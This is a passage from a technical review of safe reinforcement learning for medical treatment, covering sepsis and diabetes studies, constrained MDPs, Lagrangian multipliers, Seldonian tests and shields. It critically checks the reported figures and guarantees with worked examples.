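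*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and Komorowski, 2019), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, was meant to help researchers learn from patient records with attention to risk. Some researchers gave up on off-policy evaluation for sepsis, and *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains why. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so an evaluation of a policy that always withheld it would give almost no weight to patients who died under treatment. The policy would score well because those deaths would barely count.

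In a 2024 position paper, Luo and colleagues called for a critical re-examination of reinforcement learning in dynamic treatment regimes. They argued that results on sepsis records depended heavily on the choice of reward and evaluation method, and that random treatment sometimes scored higher than the trained systems. Luo continued this argument in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, and recommended comparing every learned policy with simple rules and with systems that only imitate doctors. Luo also recommended testing on separate groups of patients to find out who might benefit.

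The AI Clinician's ranking against doctors has since reversed. In Liang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, it scored 0.487 on the MIMIC-III records, while the doctors scored 0.528. It also scored below the doctors on two other databases. The comparison used a different estimator, so it doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, but a hospital could not safely have relied on either ranking.

### How often learned policies break the guidelines

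Liang and colleagues designed their system to learn from both what hospitals record and when, because staff measure and write more when a patient is getting worse. They then tested whether limits on guideline violations would help. They scored each action 1 if it broke a rule based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international set of treatment guidelines, and 0 otherwise. Their examples of violations are giving a high vasopressor dose before the patient has had adequate fluids, and continuing aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilised.

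| Policy | Estimated value | Guideline violations |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.528 | 7.9% |
| No limit, measurements only | 0.591 | 18.2% |
| No limit, full system | 0.679 | 13.1% |
| With limit, measurements only | 0.582 | 7.8% |
| With limit, full system | 0.662 | 5.3% |

The unconstrained learners broke the guidelines more often than the doctors, even though they learned by imitating the doctors' decisions. The reward counted only survival, so the learners gave more weight to a recorded violation whenever the patient seemed to do better than expected. Giving the learner the notes and the pattern of recording as well lowered the violation rate from 18.2% to 13.1%. Adding the limit lowered it much further but slightly reduced the estimated value.

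The limit was 0.10, and it applied to the average:

E[(C₁ + … + C_H) / H] ≤ 0.10

C₁ to C_H are the costs of the successive decisions. With 18 decisions in 72 hours, the limit allows an average of 1.8 violations for a patient who stays the whole time. If the table's percentages are shares of decisions, the best policy still averages 0.95 violations per full course. Because the limit applies only to the average, some patients could experience many more. The limit was also looser than current practice, since a policy could break the guidelines a quarter more often than the doctors did and still comply.

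It isn't clear that the limit produced the improvement. The training objective adds λ × (average cost − 0.10) to the quantity the system tries to minimise. If λ is fixed, the 0.10 only adds a constant, which has no effect on what the system learns. If λ adjusts during training, learners that would otherwise reach 13% or 18% should settle near 10%, because stricter compliance reduces their reward. They ended at 5.3% and 7.8%, which suggests that the penalty was stronger than the limit required.

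None of the learned policies treated anyone, so their percentages describe recommendations. If the checker took each patient's condition from the records, "adequate fluids" refers to the fluids the doctors gave. A policy could then recommend too little fluid in the morning and a high vasopressor dose in the afternoon, and the second recommendation would pass the check because a doctor had given enough fluid. A fair count would follow the effects of the policy's own choices, which requires a model of the patient or a clinical trial.

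The estimated values need similar caution. They come from fitted Q-evaluation, which learns a value function for the new policy from the records without using importance weights. This prevents a few patients from dominating the estimate, but where records are sparse, the estimate depends on the fitted function. The 95% confidence interval for the unconstrained full system, 0.673 to 0.686, reflects variation between samples of patients, not errors in the fitted function. Liang and colleagues appear to have used the same measure to select the final model. They describe their results as observational evidence that does not replace a prospective test.

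### A 78% reduction in simulated deaths

Yan and colleagues report that their method, OGSRL, reduced estimated mortality from 6.32% under standard care to 1.38%. The method trains a policy inside a model built from 18,923 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III. A component called the guardian identifies combinations of patient state and treatment that are rare in the records, and training limits how often the policy may reach them. Training also limits low blood oxygen and low urine output.

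The 1.38% figure is based on simulated deaths. Starting from a real patient's condition, the policy picks a treatment, and the simulator predicts what happens next from similar moments in past records. This repeats until the simulated patient dies or the time runs out. The policy was trained in a simulator of the same kind, built from part of the same data. If patients with similar records did well on low doses because they were less ill in some unrecorded way, both simulators would wrongly attribute the good outcomes to the low doses. The policy would then learn to choose low doses in training, and the evaluation would score it well for doing so.

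Such an error is likely here, because the 13 features that describe a patient don't include blood pressure. Low blood pressure leads doctors to give vasopressors and also makes death more likely. Two patients with the same oxygen and urine readings count as similar even if one is in shock. The 6.32% is also hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues report that 13.2% of their MIMIC-III sepsis patients died in hospital, and Gottesman and colleagues put mortality within 90 days at 21%. The cohorts differ, and a simulation of about 20 four-hour steps also leaves out patients who die later. Yan and colleagues give a margin of error for every learned policy but not for standard care, so they may have compared simulated deaths with recorded ones.

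The physiological results are more modest. Compared with standard care, the policy cut the number of low-oxygen states by about half. It cut low-urine states, which it was trained to avoid, by only about a fifth.

Yan and colleagues also prove a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, a policy trained by their method is close to the best available and keeps its average safety costs within the limits. Here β is the accepted risk of leaving the territory the records cover within H steps, and δ allows for unlucky data. The designer also has to train against a stricter limit, with a safety margin that covers errors in the model. One part of that margin is:

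ε_H = γ^(H+1) × (2 − γ) × c_max / (1 − γ)²

c_max is the highest possible cost of one step. The argument requires γ to be close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and H = 20, roughly the length of the records, ε_H is about 8,200 × c_max. But the total discounted cost of any policy can't exceed 100 × c_max. Subtracting the margin from any meaningful limit gives a negative number, which no policy can meet, so with these values the theorem guarantees nothing about any policy.

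Another part of the margin shrinks as the number of records N grows, but very slowly. With 13 features and two drugs, its statistical term is proportional to √(log(1/δ) / (N × h²⁸)), where h is the width over which the model averages similar patients. With h at 0.5 and δ at 0.05, reducing that term to 0.1 would require about 80 billion recorded decisions, and the study had fewer than 400,000.

The bound for the guardian in the May 2025 version also looks wrong. Read literally, it implies that if two of the guardian's tolerance settings differ by 0.01, 13 recorded decisions are enough to be 95% confident that the guardian accepts only familiar cases. The standard inequality for such problems would require about 15,000 just to check a single region fixed in advance.

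Besides requiring enough data, the proof assumes that the probabilities behind the records vary smoothly and that no combination inside the covered territory is rarer than some fixed minimum. Yan and colleagues call the second assumption strong in general but reasonable for this setting. They describe the step that extends the result from the model to real patients as heuristic. The experiments also replace the guardian in the proof with a simpler approximation. Treating the model's predictions as the effects of treatment assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the doctors' choices and survival, and the missing blood pressure makes that hard to accept.

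Keeping a policy to situations and treatments that are common in the records is still a sensible precaution, and the 167,000 figure is an example of what can happen without it. But the guardian, like inferred limits, will allow any mistake that enough doctors made.

### Does offline learning make guarantees during learning unnecessary?

A system trained on past records can't hurt anyone while it learns, so it avoids the 100 forbidden treatments in the ε-greedy example. A designer might therefore argue that only the finished policy needs a guarantee.

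However, the finished policy has never treated a patient. The policy that Yan and colleagues trained matched the doctors in about 55% of decisions, so over 20 decisions it would differ from them about nine times. The evidence for each different choice is an estimate of the kind described above. Even if the designer doesn't call the first use of the policy an experiment, it is one for the first patients to receive those treatments, because their outcomes supply the results that the records lacked.

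Designers can make that experiment smaller by keeping the policy close to current practice. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this, and suggest using such systems to propose small changes to explore further. If a policy chooses only among treatments that doctors commonly give to such patients, and a doctor approves each choice, the added risk may be little more than the risk of seeing a different doctor. The possible benefit is also smaller. A policy that is predicted to bring a large improvement usually has to depart further from the records, where the evidence for the improvement is weakest.

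Hard constraints therefore have to apply from the first patient. A check against the recorded allergy list doesn't depend on learned values, so it works as well on the first day as on the thousandth. Researchers have built a filter that checks sepsis treatment in this way as the system runs. Such a filter can't show that a permitted treatment is better than the doctor's choice, and only a prospective trial can test that properly.

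Learning usually continues after a hospital starts using the policy. If doctors follow its advice, new records contain fewer examples of the alternatives, so later evaluations have less evidence for comparing them with the policy. A hospital that retrains the system every year on records that include the policy's own results is learning online, and the policy's mistakes affect the patients treated between updates.

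## Learning under a limit on harm

A hospital whose system keeps learning from its patients has to decide how much harm the learning may cause. Designers usually set this limit with a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a measure of harm and a limit on it to the standard model. The limit protects patients less than it may seem to, because it applies to average harm and common training methods exceed it while they learn. Each stronger guarantee depends on something the designer must know before learning begins.

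### Putting a price on violations

Each action now has a cost C(s, a) as well as a reward, and the designer sets a limit d on the expected total cost:

maximise V_R(π) subject to V_C(π) ≤ d

V_R(π) is the policy's expected total reward and V_C(π) is its expected total cost. If each violation has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, V_C(π) is the expected number of violations per course of treatment, so d is a limit on the average number of violations. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives costs their own discount factor. In medicine this factor should usually be 1, so that a late violation counts as much as an early one.

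The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price, λ, called the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = V_R(π) − λ(V_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a policy within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. For a policy over the limit, L falls without bound as λ rises. The policy with the highest worst-case L is therefore the policy with the highest reward within the limit.

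To find it, the method alternates between two steps. While λ is fixed, λd is a constant, so the system only has to maximise the expected total of R − λC, which any ordinary reinforcement learning method can do. Then the multiplier changes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_C(π) − d))

The price rises when expected cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. The step size η sets how fast.

Suppose a forbidden treatment gains 5 units of reward, each violation counts as 1 unit of harm, the limit on harm is zero and η is 0.05. The multiplier λ starts at zero and rises by 0.05 after each violation. The system chooses the forbidden treatment as long as 5 − λ is positive. After 20 violations, λ is 1 and the treatment still has a net gain of 4. The net gain reaches zero only after 100 violations, when λ is 5. If each decision concerns a different patient, 100 people receive the forbidden treatment before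 the penalty is large enough to prevent it.

A step size of 0.5 would reduce the count to 10, and a starting multiplier above 5 would reduce it to zero. But the designer doesn't know the gain in advance, and a gain of 25 would require a multiplier of 25. Large steps also make the multiplier jump after every run of bad luck. Goodall and colleagues list sensitivity to the starting value and step size among the method's drawbacks, along with frequent large violations during training as the policy moves in and out of the permitted region.

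If the limit is above zero, violations continue after the multiplier has settled. Suppose the limit is two violations per 100 decisions. Each violation then raises the multiplier by 0.05 × 0.98, or 0.049, and each compliant decision lowers it by 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001. Once the multiplier passes 5, the system complies for about 49 decisions, until the multiplier falls back below 5 and the system violates the constraint again. This cycle repeats indefinitely and produces one violation in every 50 decisions, the rate the designer allowed.

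### One patient in ten

Suppose a hospital scores mild nausea as 1 point of harm and permanent kidney damage as 10, and limits average harm to 1 point per patient. One policy gives every patient mild nausea. Another causes permanent kidney damage in one patient in ten and leaves the rest unharmed. Both average 1 point per patient and so meet the limit, and the method will choose whichever earns more reward.

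The harm may be concentrated in one group of patients. Every patient harmed may have had kidney disease on admission, for example, so a doctor could have identified them all beforehand. A separate limit for patients with kidney disease would help, but the designer has to think of the group and have enough data on it. Separate limits for each stage of care, as in the diabetes regimes described earlier, control when harm occurs but not which patients suffer it. Scoring kidney damage at 100 points would reduce the permitted rate to one patient in a hundred but would not forbid the damage.

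Optimisation makes this worse because, when violations bring reward, the best policy under an average limit tends to cause as much harm as the limit allows, and to cause it where each unit of harm brings the most reward. If the limit is kidney damage in 10% of patients, a doctor who causes it in 2% doesn't treat the remaining 8% as permission to cause more.

An average limit is still appropriate for some harms. Insulin causes occasional mild low blood sugar under any useful policy, so a ban on these episodes would rule out treatment. If the average is taken over many days for one patient, the person who has the mild episodes also benefits from better blood sugar control. Average limits also suit shared resources, such as nurses' time or the number of phone prompts a clinic sends. A benefits office could reasonably limit the average wait for a decision, but an average limit would not be appropriate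 for suspensions without notice.

### Starting from a safe policy

Even for harms that suit an average limit, the 100 violations remain a problem. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021; not the team behind the diabetes regimes) asked whether a system could avoid them. They found that this depends on whether the designer already has a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost c⁰ is below the limit rather than equal to it.

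Their measure of what safety costs is regret, the reward lost by using the policies the system tried instead of π*, the best policy within the limit. If π_k is the policy used for patient k, regret over K patients is:

regret(K) = [V_R(π*) − V_R(π₁)] + … + [V_R(π*) − V_R(π_K)]

Given a policy known to be strictly safe, the algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − δ of keeping every policy it uses within the limit. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows in proportion to √K, where K is the number of patients. Total regret is therefore about ten times as large after 10,000 patients as after 100, and the average loss per patient is about a tenth as large. Several earlier algorithms had regret of the same order, but their violations of the limit also grew with √K.

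The algorithm combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. It starts from the averages observed so far and adds a margin to each:

reward used = average reward + α × √(Z/N)

cost used = average cost + (1 + H|S|) × √(Z/N)

N is the number of times the system has tried the action in that state at that step. H is the number of decisions in a course of treatment, |S| is the number of states, α is a large constant, and Z grows slowly with the number of patients and the confidence required. The system therefore estimates that a treatment with few trials is both more rewarding and more harmful than its record suggests. Optimism about the reward leads the system to try the treatment, while pessimism about the harm limits how often it may do so.

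Before each patient, the algorithm recalculates these figures. If the safe policy's pessimistic cost is not yet below the midpoint between c⁰ and the limit, it uses that policy again. Otherwise, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

In a simplified example with a single decision, the limit is harm to 10% of patients, and the safe policy is known to harm 4%. Nobody has tried the new treatment, so the algorithm's pessimistic estimate of its harm starts at 100%. The algorithm can still give the treatment to one patient in 16, because 1/16 × 100% + 15/16 × 4% is exactly 10%. If the treatment turns out to be mostly harmless, the estimate falls and more patients can receive the treatment.

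But suppose the treatment does harm everyone who receives it. Of the first 1,600 patients, about 100 would receive it and be harmed, and about 60 of the other 1,500 would also be harmed. This would still be "zero violation" under the theorem, which requires only that each policy's expected harm stay within 10%, not that every patient avoid harm.

The margins are also far too wide for a realistic clinical problem. The sepsis experiments described earlier had 750 patient states and 25 treatments. With 20 decisions per course and a limit one unit above the safe policy's harm, the multiplier on the harm margin is 15,001, and the algorithm would use only the safe policy for more than ten trillion patients. Even with five states, two actions, two decisions and a gap of half a unit, it would run nearly 190,000 courses before trying anything else, at 95% confidence and with a million courses planned.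 The result proves that safe learning under an average limit is possible in principle. A hospital would need a method that learns about one patient from similar patients, which this proof doesn't cover.

### What could serve as the safe policy

In medicine, the obvious candidate for the safe policy is current standard care. A hospital can estimate the average harm of standard care from its records. Liu and colleagues show that the designer need not know c⁰ exactly, because the system can run the safe policy for a while and measure it. In Liang and colleagues' sepsis study, standard care would have qualified, because doctors broke the guidelines less often than the limit allowed.

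If a hospital wants to cause no more harm than it does today, its limit equals the harm from standard care. Standard care is then not strictly safe, and the guarantee no longer applies unless somebody knows a more cautious policy. Doing nothing is rarely a safe policy in medicine. Withholding treatment from a patient with septic shock, for example, is likely to kill her. Even when a strictly safe policy is known, the main term of the regret bound is divided by d − c⁰, the gap between the limit and that policy's expected harm, so halving the gap doubles the term.

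Law often has a better candidate. The benefits office can keep paying and pass the file to an officer, which can't break the rule against suspension without notice. But if a second limit applies to delay, sending every file to an officer may break it, and the office then needs a policy that is strictly within both limits. The authority that closes unsafe buildings has no easy default. Waiting may leave people in a building that collapses, and closing at once may deny the owner a hearing. Its best candidate is to refer the case to an official on duty at all hours who can decide whether there is an emergency.

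The proof depends on the safe policy staying safe, wherever that policy comes from. The probabilities of harm and recovery must be the same for the last patient as for the first. A new strain of infection or a change in the statute can make a safe policy unsafe, and the algorithm does not check for this.

### When nobody knows a safe policy

Suppose a strictly safe policy exists but nobody knows what it is. The system's first choices may then exceed the limit. For this case Liu and colleagues use a multiplier, but train against a limit that starts stricter than the real one and moves toward it as data accumulate. They prove that the total excess over the real limit stays below a fixed bound however many patients follow, provided the designer knows the expected harm of some safe policy.

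A "bounded" excess is a weak guarantee for two reasons. First, the bound is fixed but can be enormous. For the sepsis problem above, it exceeds a quadrillion units of harm, even without its unstated constants. Second, it applies to the net total, so very cautious policies for some patients offset dangerous policies for others. If the policy for one patient is 3 units over the limit and the policies for the next three are each 1 unit under, the net excess is zero.

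In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) object to this kind of offsetting. In their example, a cost alternates between −1 and +1 over 100 episodes, and any cost above zero is a violation. The net violation is zero, although half the episodes break the constraint. They therefore add up only the positive costs across all decisions.

Under this stricter count, violations are unavoidable without knowledge of which actions are safe. Wei and colleagues prove that total violation must grow at least in proportion to √K in the worst case, and their algorithm matches that rate. It tries risky-looking actions early to identify which ones to avoid later. Its multiplier never falls, so compliant decisions don't reduce the penalty for later violations.

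If a drug is contraindicated, this early exploration would harm the first patients for the benefit of later ones. When the designer can list the forbidden actions, as with recorded allergies, a shield can block them from the start. Otherwise, the lower bound means that no algorithm can eliminate the violations unless someone first supplies more knowledge.

### Testing a policy before adopting it

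Another approach is to leave the current policy in place until the data show that a new one is safe. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) calls such methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The designer states the unwanted behaviour and the acceptable probability of error. The algorithm uses one part of its data to find a promising policy and the rest to test whether that policy meets the requirement with the required confidence. If the policy fails the test, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

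The medical experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. A standard formula sets the insulin dose before a meal from the carbohydrate in the meal and the current blood sugar, and the algorithm adjusted two numbers in that formula for each patient. It could adopt new settings only if a separate safety test established, with enough confidence, that they would not make low blood sugar more common. A conventional method without this test sometimes adopted settings that did make it more common. The experiment is several years old and involved no real patients, but the idea of a separate test remains useful.

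The amount of data needed depends on how the test calculates its confidence bound. Suppose 10% of patients have low blood sugar under the current policy, and 14 of 200 test patients, or 7%, have it under the new one. If the test assumes the estimate follows a normal distribution, the 95% upper bound is 9.97% and the new policy just passes. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need that assumption, gives an upper bound of 15.7%, so the policy fails. At the same 7% rate, it would take nearly 1,700 patients to pass.

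If the test data come from a different policy, each patient also needs a weight, as in off-policy evaluation. With weights of up to 10, the Hoeffding test could need a hundred times as many patients. Such a test also assumes, as the sepsis studies did, that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome.

Repeated testing weakens the guarantee unless the designer allows for it. If a hospital tests 20 unsafe policies on separate data, each with a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Requiring 99.75% confidence in each test would keep the overall chance at or below 5%, but each test would need more data. The usual requirement limits average harm, so a policy can pass even if its harm is concentrated on a few patients. If the algorithm returns "No solution found", the hospital keeps its existing policy, so that policy has to be acceptable.

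### Asking a mentor

A safety test works on data already collected, but a system that meets an unfamiliar case needs an answer before it acts. If one of two actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no algorithm can guarantee a good choice. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* by letting the system ask a mentor, such as a supervising doctor.

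The system chooses an action for the current case, then finds the most similar earlier case in which the mentor chose that action. If the two cases are similar enough, the system takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor, then follows and stores the answer. It also occasionally asks at random, which helps it predict the mentor's choices.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the system runs longer, its average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of decisions on which it asks the mentor falls towards zero. Unlike the algorithm that starts from a safe policy, theirs doesn't need a fresh start with each new patient, so the result covers irreversible mistakes. However, the result compares the system only with its mentor, so the system may learn to be careless if the mentor is.

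The guarantee depends on what the paper calls local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one case must be almost as safe in a similar case. The paper's example is a spot on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually mean much the same risk. Under many rules in medicine and law, however, a small difference can change whether an action is safe or lawful. Two patients' records may differ only in whether they list a penicillin allergy, yet the drug that cures one patient may kill the other. A suspension that is unlawful on day 13 of a fourteen-day notice period is lawful a day later. The measure of similarity has to place such cases far apart, or separate hard constraints have to cover them.

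Asking can also take up a lot of the mentor's time, because the share of decisions that need a question may fall towards zero very slowly. The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features that describe a case. Leaving out constants, the bound for two features and a million decisions is 100,000 questions, or 10% of decisions. With the 13 features that Yan and colleagues used for sepsis, it is about 610,000, or 61%, and would fall to 10% only after 10²⁸ decisions. The system might ask fewer questions in practice, since patients aren't spread evenly over every possible combination of features, but a hospital couldn't rely on the theorem to plan its staffing.

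The system asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar, not when an action is irreversible, so after seeing many amputations it might recommend another without asking. A designer who wants a surgeon to approve every amputation, or an official to approve every eviction, has to list those actions and require approval each time, which is a hard constraint that doesn't rely on any theorem about similarity.

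### Harm between visits

All these methods check safety when the system makes a decision, but a patient's condition also changes between decisions. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, may be acceptable at noon and at four o'clock but dangerously high at two. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) makes the limit at each visit stricter to allow for how far the patient's condition could drift before the next one. The policy chooses both the treatment and the time of the next visit.

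Suppose lactate must stay below 8.5 mmol/L and can rise by at most 0.5 an hour. If the next visit is in four hours, the patient's level must be no more than 6.5 now. A patient at 7 has to be seen again within three hours. The general form of the check is:

g(x) + L × D ≤ 0

Here x is the patient's state, g(x) is zero or less when that state is safe, D is the greatest likely drift before the next visit, and L is the most that g can change per unit of drift.

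To keep the chance of any unsafe moment over K visits below α, the method allows a probability of at most α/(2K) at each visit that the check fails, and the same probability that the patient drifts further than D. With eight visits and α at 5%, each limit is about 0.3%. The size of D depends on what the designer knows about the random influences on the patient. In this example, if the designer knows only their average total between visits, the allowance for them has to be 320 times that average. If they follow a distribution with thin tails, the average plus about 3.4 times a measure of their spread is enough. Relying only on the average is easier to defend, but the larger D may leave no permitted treatment for a patient who is already ill.

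Wang and colleagues tested the approach on a simulator built from the records of one sepsis patient, with eight visits and a lactate limit of 8.5. They ran each policy 500 times. With a constrained training method called CPO, the policy that chose its own visit times was safe in 100% of runs, while the policy with evenly spaced visits was safe in 0.6%. Two methods that also chose visit times but had no safety constraint were safe in only 26% and 3% of runs.

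These percentages cover only the period from 20 hours onwards, although the theorem applies to the whole course. The limit is also lenient. Wang and colleagues note that lactate levels above 2 are abnormal and that levels above 4 are associated with significantly higher mortality, but average lactate under their best CPO policy was 6.2. The experiments also used a constant margin instead of the calculated one. Results from one simulated patient are weak evidence about others. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, have since built a benchmark with separate simulators for different patients, which allows a broader test.

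The guarantee covers the finished policy, not training, so it can't replace a safe starting policy or a mentor. It also assumes that the doctor can observe the patient's full state at each visit and that the bound on drift is correct. The second assumption is harder to meet. Wang and colleagues propose estimating the bound from how much a patient's state changes from one visit to the next. If lactate is 6 when the doctor leaves, rises to 10, and returns to 6 before she comes back, the records show no drift, and the estimated margin will be too small to prevent the kind of harm it was meant for.

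## Blocking forbidden actions while the system learns

A stricter limit at today's visit leaves room for what may happen before the next one. A shield applies the same idea to every action, blocking any that would break a constraint now or could make a later violation unavoidable. The designer builds the shield before learning begins, so the system doesn't have to discover the constraint by breaking it.

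### Three days of a drug

Suppose a patient needs at least 2 units of a drug on each of three days and may receive no more than 10 units in total. A system learning which doses work best proposes 7 units for day one. This dose breaks neither limit, so a checker that looks only at that day's order would approve it. But it leaves only 3 units for the remaining two days, which need at least 4, so by day three the hospital must either give too little or exceed the total.

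A designer can build a shield against this in four steps:

1. Specify what must never happen, which here is a day with less than 2 units or a total above 10. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write such requirements in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "at the next step".
2. Model what may follow each action. This model needs only the day and the units given so far.
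3. Work backwards to find the states from which the system can stay safe. Before day three, a total above 8 is dangerous, because even the minimum dose would take it past 10. Before day two, a total above 6 is dangerous, because the minimum dose would take it past 8. In a larger model, a program repeats this step until it finds no more dangerous states.
4. Allow only actions that lead to one of the remaining states, whatever the environment does.

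For this patient, the shield comes down to one line:

2 ≤ today's dose ≤ 10 − (units given so far) − 2 × (days still to come)

On day one the upper limit is 10 − 0 − 4, or 6 units. A patient who gets 6 must then get exactly 2 on each remaining day, while a patient who gets 3 may get up to 5 on day two. The system can still learn whether 6, 2 and 2 works better than 3, 3 and 4, and the amounts it tries at random also stay within the limits.

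Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a water tank that holds 100 litres. Its valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds and may let in 2 litres a second, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. They also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice could rule out.

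The model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety. The dosing model omits blood pressure and survival rate, so a hospital can enforce the two limits exactly without knowing which doses work. Leaving them out also keeps the calculation manageable. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

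A shield can act before the system chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions. In the dosing example, the list runs from 2 to 6 units. The system still chooses from the list, but its learning method has to be able to accept one. Some common methods, including deep Q-learning, have versions that can.

Alternatively, the shield can act after the system chooses. If the system proposes 8 units, the shield replaces them with a safe dose, such as 6. This works with any learning method, and even with a policy that has finished training. But the designer must decide what the system should learn from proposing a dose the patient never received. One option is to penalize the proposal, so that the system learns to avoid it without harming anyone. Another is to credit the proposal with the reward that followed the 6 units. The system may then keep proposing 8, which does no harm as long as the shield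 keeps replacing it.

Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases, because even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested policies with the shield off, running the current policy through 1,000 games every 10,000 training steps. Policies trained behind a shield broke the safety rule more often than policies trained without one. A hospital that trains a system behind a shield therefore can't switch the shield off later on the grounds that the system has learned to follow the rules.

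Shields can make learning faster or slower. In a simulation described in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone with a shield learned its task much faster because it didn't have to learn how to avoid collisions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports the opposite in a task where the system has to reach a goal without running out of fuel. The shield kept sending the system back to refuel, and in very short runs it never reached the goal, while an unshielded system often did because it risked running out.

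### Worst cases and probabilities

An absolute shield guards against every outcome its model allows, however unlikely. Suppose the pump may deliver up to half a unit more than the doctor orders each day. The worst case is 1.5 extra units over three days, so the limit for day one falls from 6 to 4.5. If the pump could deliver up to 1.5 extra units a day, the limit would fall to 1.5, which is below the 2 units the patient needs. No absolute shield exists for that pump, so the hospital would have to relax a requirement or find a better pump.

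A probabilistic shield allows actions that carry a small risk of breaking a rule. For each action, it calculates the chance of a violation within a set number of steps, assuming that the system acts as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks the action if that chance exceeds a threshold, ε. The number of steps has to be finite because even a tiny risk, repeated indefinitely, eventually leads to a violation.

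Suppose the pump is accurate, but on each of days two and three the patient has an independent 10% chance of needing 4 units instead of 2.

| Dose on day one | Units left | Chance of falling short later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0% |
| 3 or 4 | 7 or 6 | 1% |
| 5 or 6 | 5 or 4 | 19% |

An absolute shield would allow only 2 units on day one. A shield with ε at 5% would allow up to 4.

The threshold applies to each decision, and the risk over a whole course can be much higher. Suppose a course has four decisions and ε is 10%. One treatment has an 8% chance of causing serious harm each time, and the alternative has none. The shield allows the risky treatment at every decision, because the risk is only 8% if the system chooses the alternative from then on. A system that chooses the risky treatment all four times has a 28% chance of causing serious harm.

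*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this weakness. A shield could track the risks already taken, but such shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. Forbidding the risky action altogether would work here, but in other problems it can leave the system with no allowed actions. A designer who wants to promise a risk of at most 10% per course therefore has to calculate it for the policy and shield together.

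### What a filter changed in sepsis treatment

Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combined constrained training with a filter that checks each action against clinical guidelines before it is carried out. They used ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from MIMIC-III records, and four constraints based on the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. Constrained training alone gave a violation rate of 22.88%, the lowest of the methods they compared, and 78.4% of simulated patients survived. With the filter, the violation rate fell to 0.41%.

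If the rates are shares of decisions, the filter cut the violations left by constrained training from about 229 per 1,000 decisions to about 4. Zhang and Mi call this a 97.2% reduction, though their figures give 98.2%.

The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions, close to the 22.5 points by which the violation rate fell. This suggests that it rarely intervened without preventing a violation. The 78.4% survival rate is for the policy without the filter, and the abstract gives no rate for the filtered version. Replacing a fifth of the decisions could have raised survival if the blocked treatments were mistakes, or lowered it if they were helping. Researchers can calculate the effect exactly because the benchmark is a complete mathematical model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does similar calculations for finished policies on the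 same benchmark.

Checking an action against a guideline also protects less than a shield does, unless the check accounts for what the action leads to later. A filter that checked only the two dosing limits would allow the 7 units on day one.

### Fixed rules and forecasts in diabetes

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a policy that is safe for one patient is safe for others. They used eight constrained learning methods to train policies, each on a single simulated child, adolescent or adult with diabetes, and then tested the policies for seven simulated days on patients not used in training. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. On the new patients, it fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for seven of the eight methods, while the eighth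 performed badly on all patients.

The researchers then added two kinds of shield to the trained policies. The first used fixed rules like those in commercial insulin pumps. If glucose was below 70, the shield ordered carbohydrate and blocked insulin. If glucose was below 100 and falling, it blocked insulin. If glucose was above 250, it ordered a correction dose unless the patient already had at least 2 units of active insulin.

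These rules often made glucose control worse because they required insulin or food in response to the latest readings. A correction dose would push glucose too low, the rules would then require food, and glucose would climb too high again. A contraindication check only blocks a drug, so this result is only weak evidence against fixed rules of that kind.

The second shield paired each of the insulin doses that the policy favoured most with every meal option and predicted the patient's glucose. It then penalised any combination that would take glucose below 80 or above an upper threshold. In type 2 patients with pumps, time in range rose by 14 points to 93% with PPO-Lag, a method that uses an adjustable multiplier, and by 13.5 points to 95% with CPO. In type 1 patients, it rose with six methods and fell very slightly with two. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points for type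 1, but the average in their table is 4.5 across all eight methods, and about 6.1 only without the two that got worse. In type 2 patients without pumps, time in range rose with every method, but glucose became more variable with three of them.

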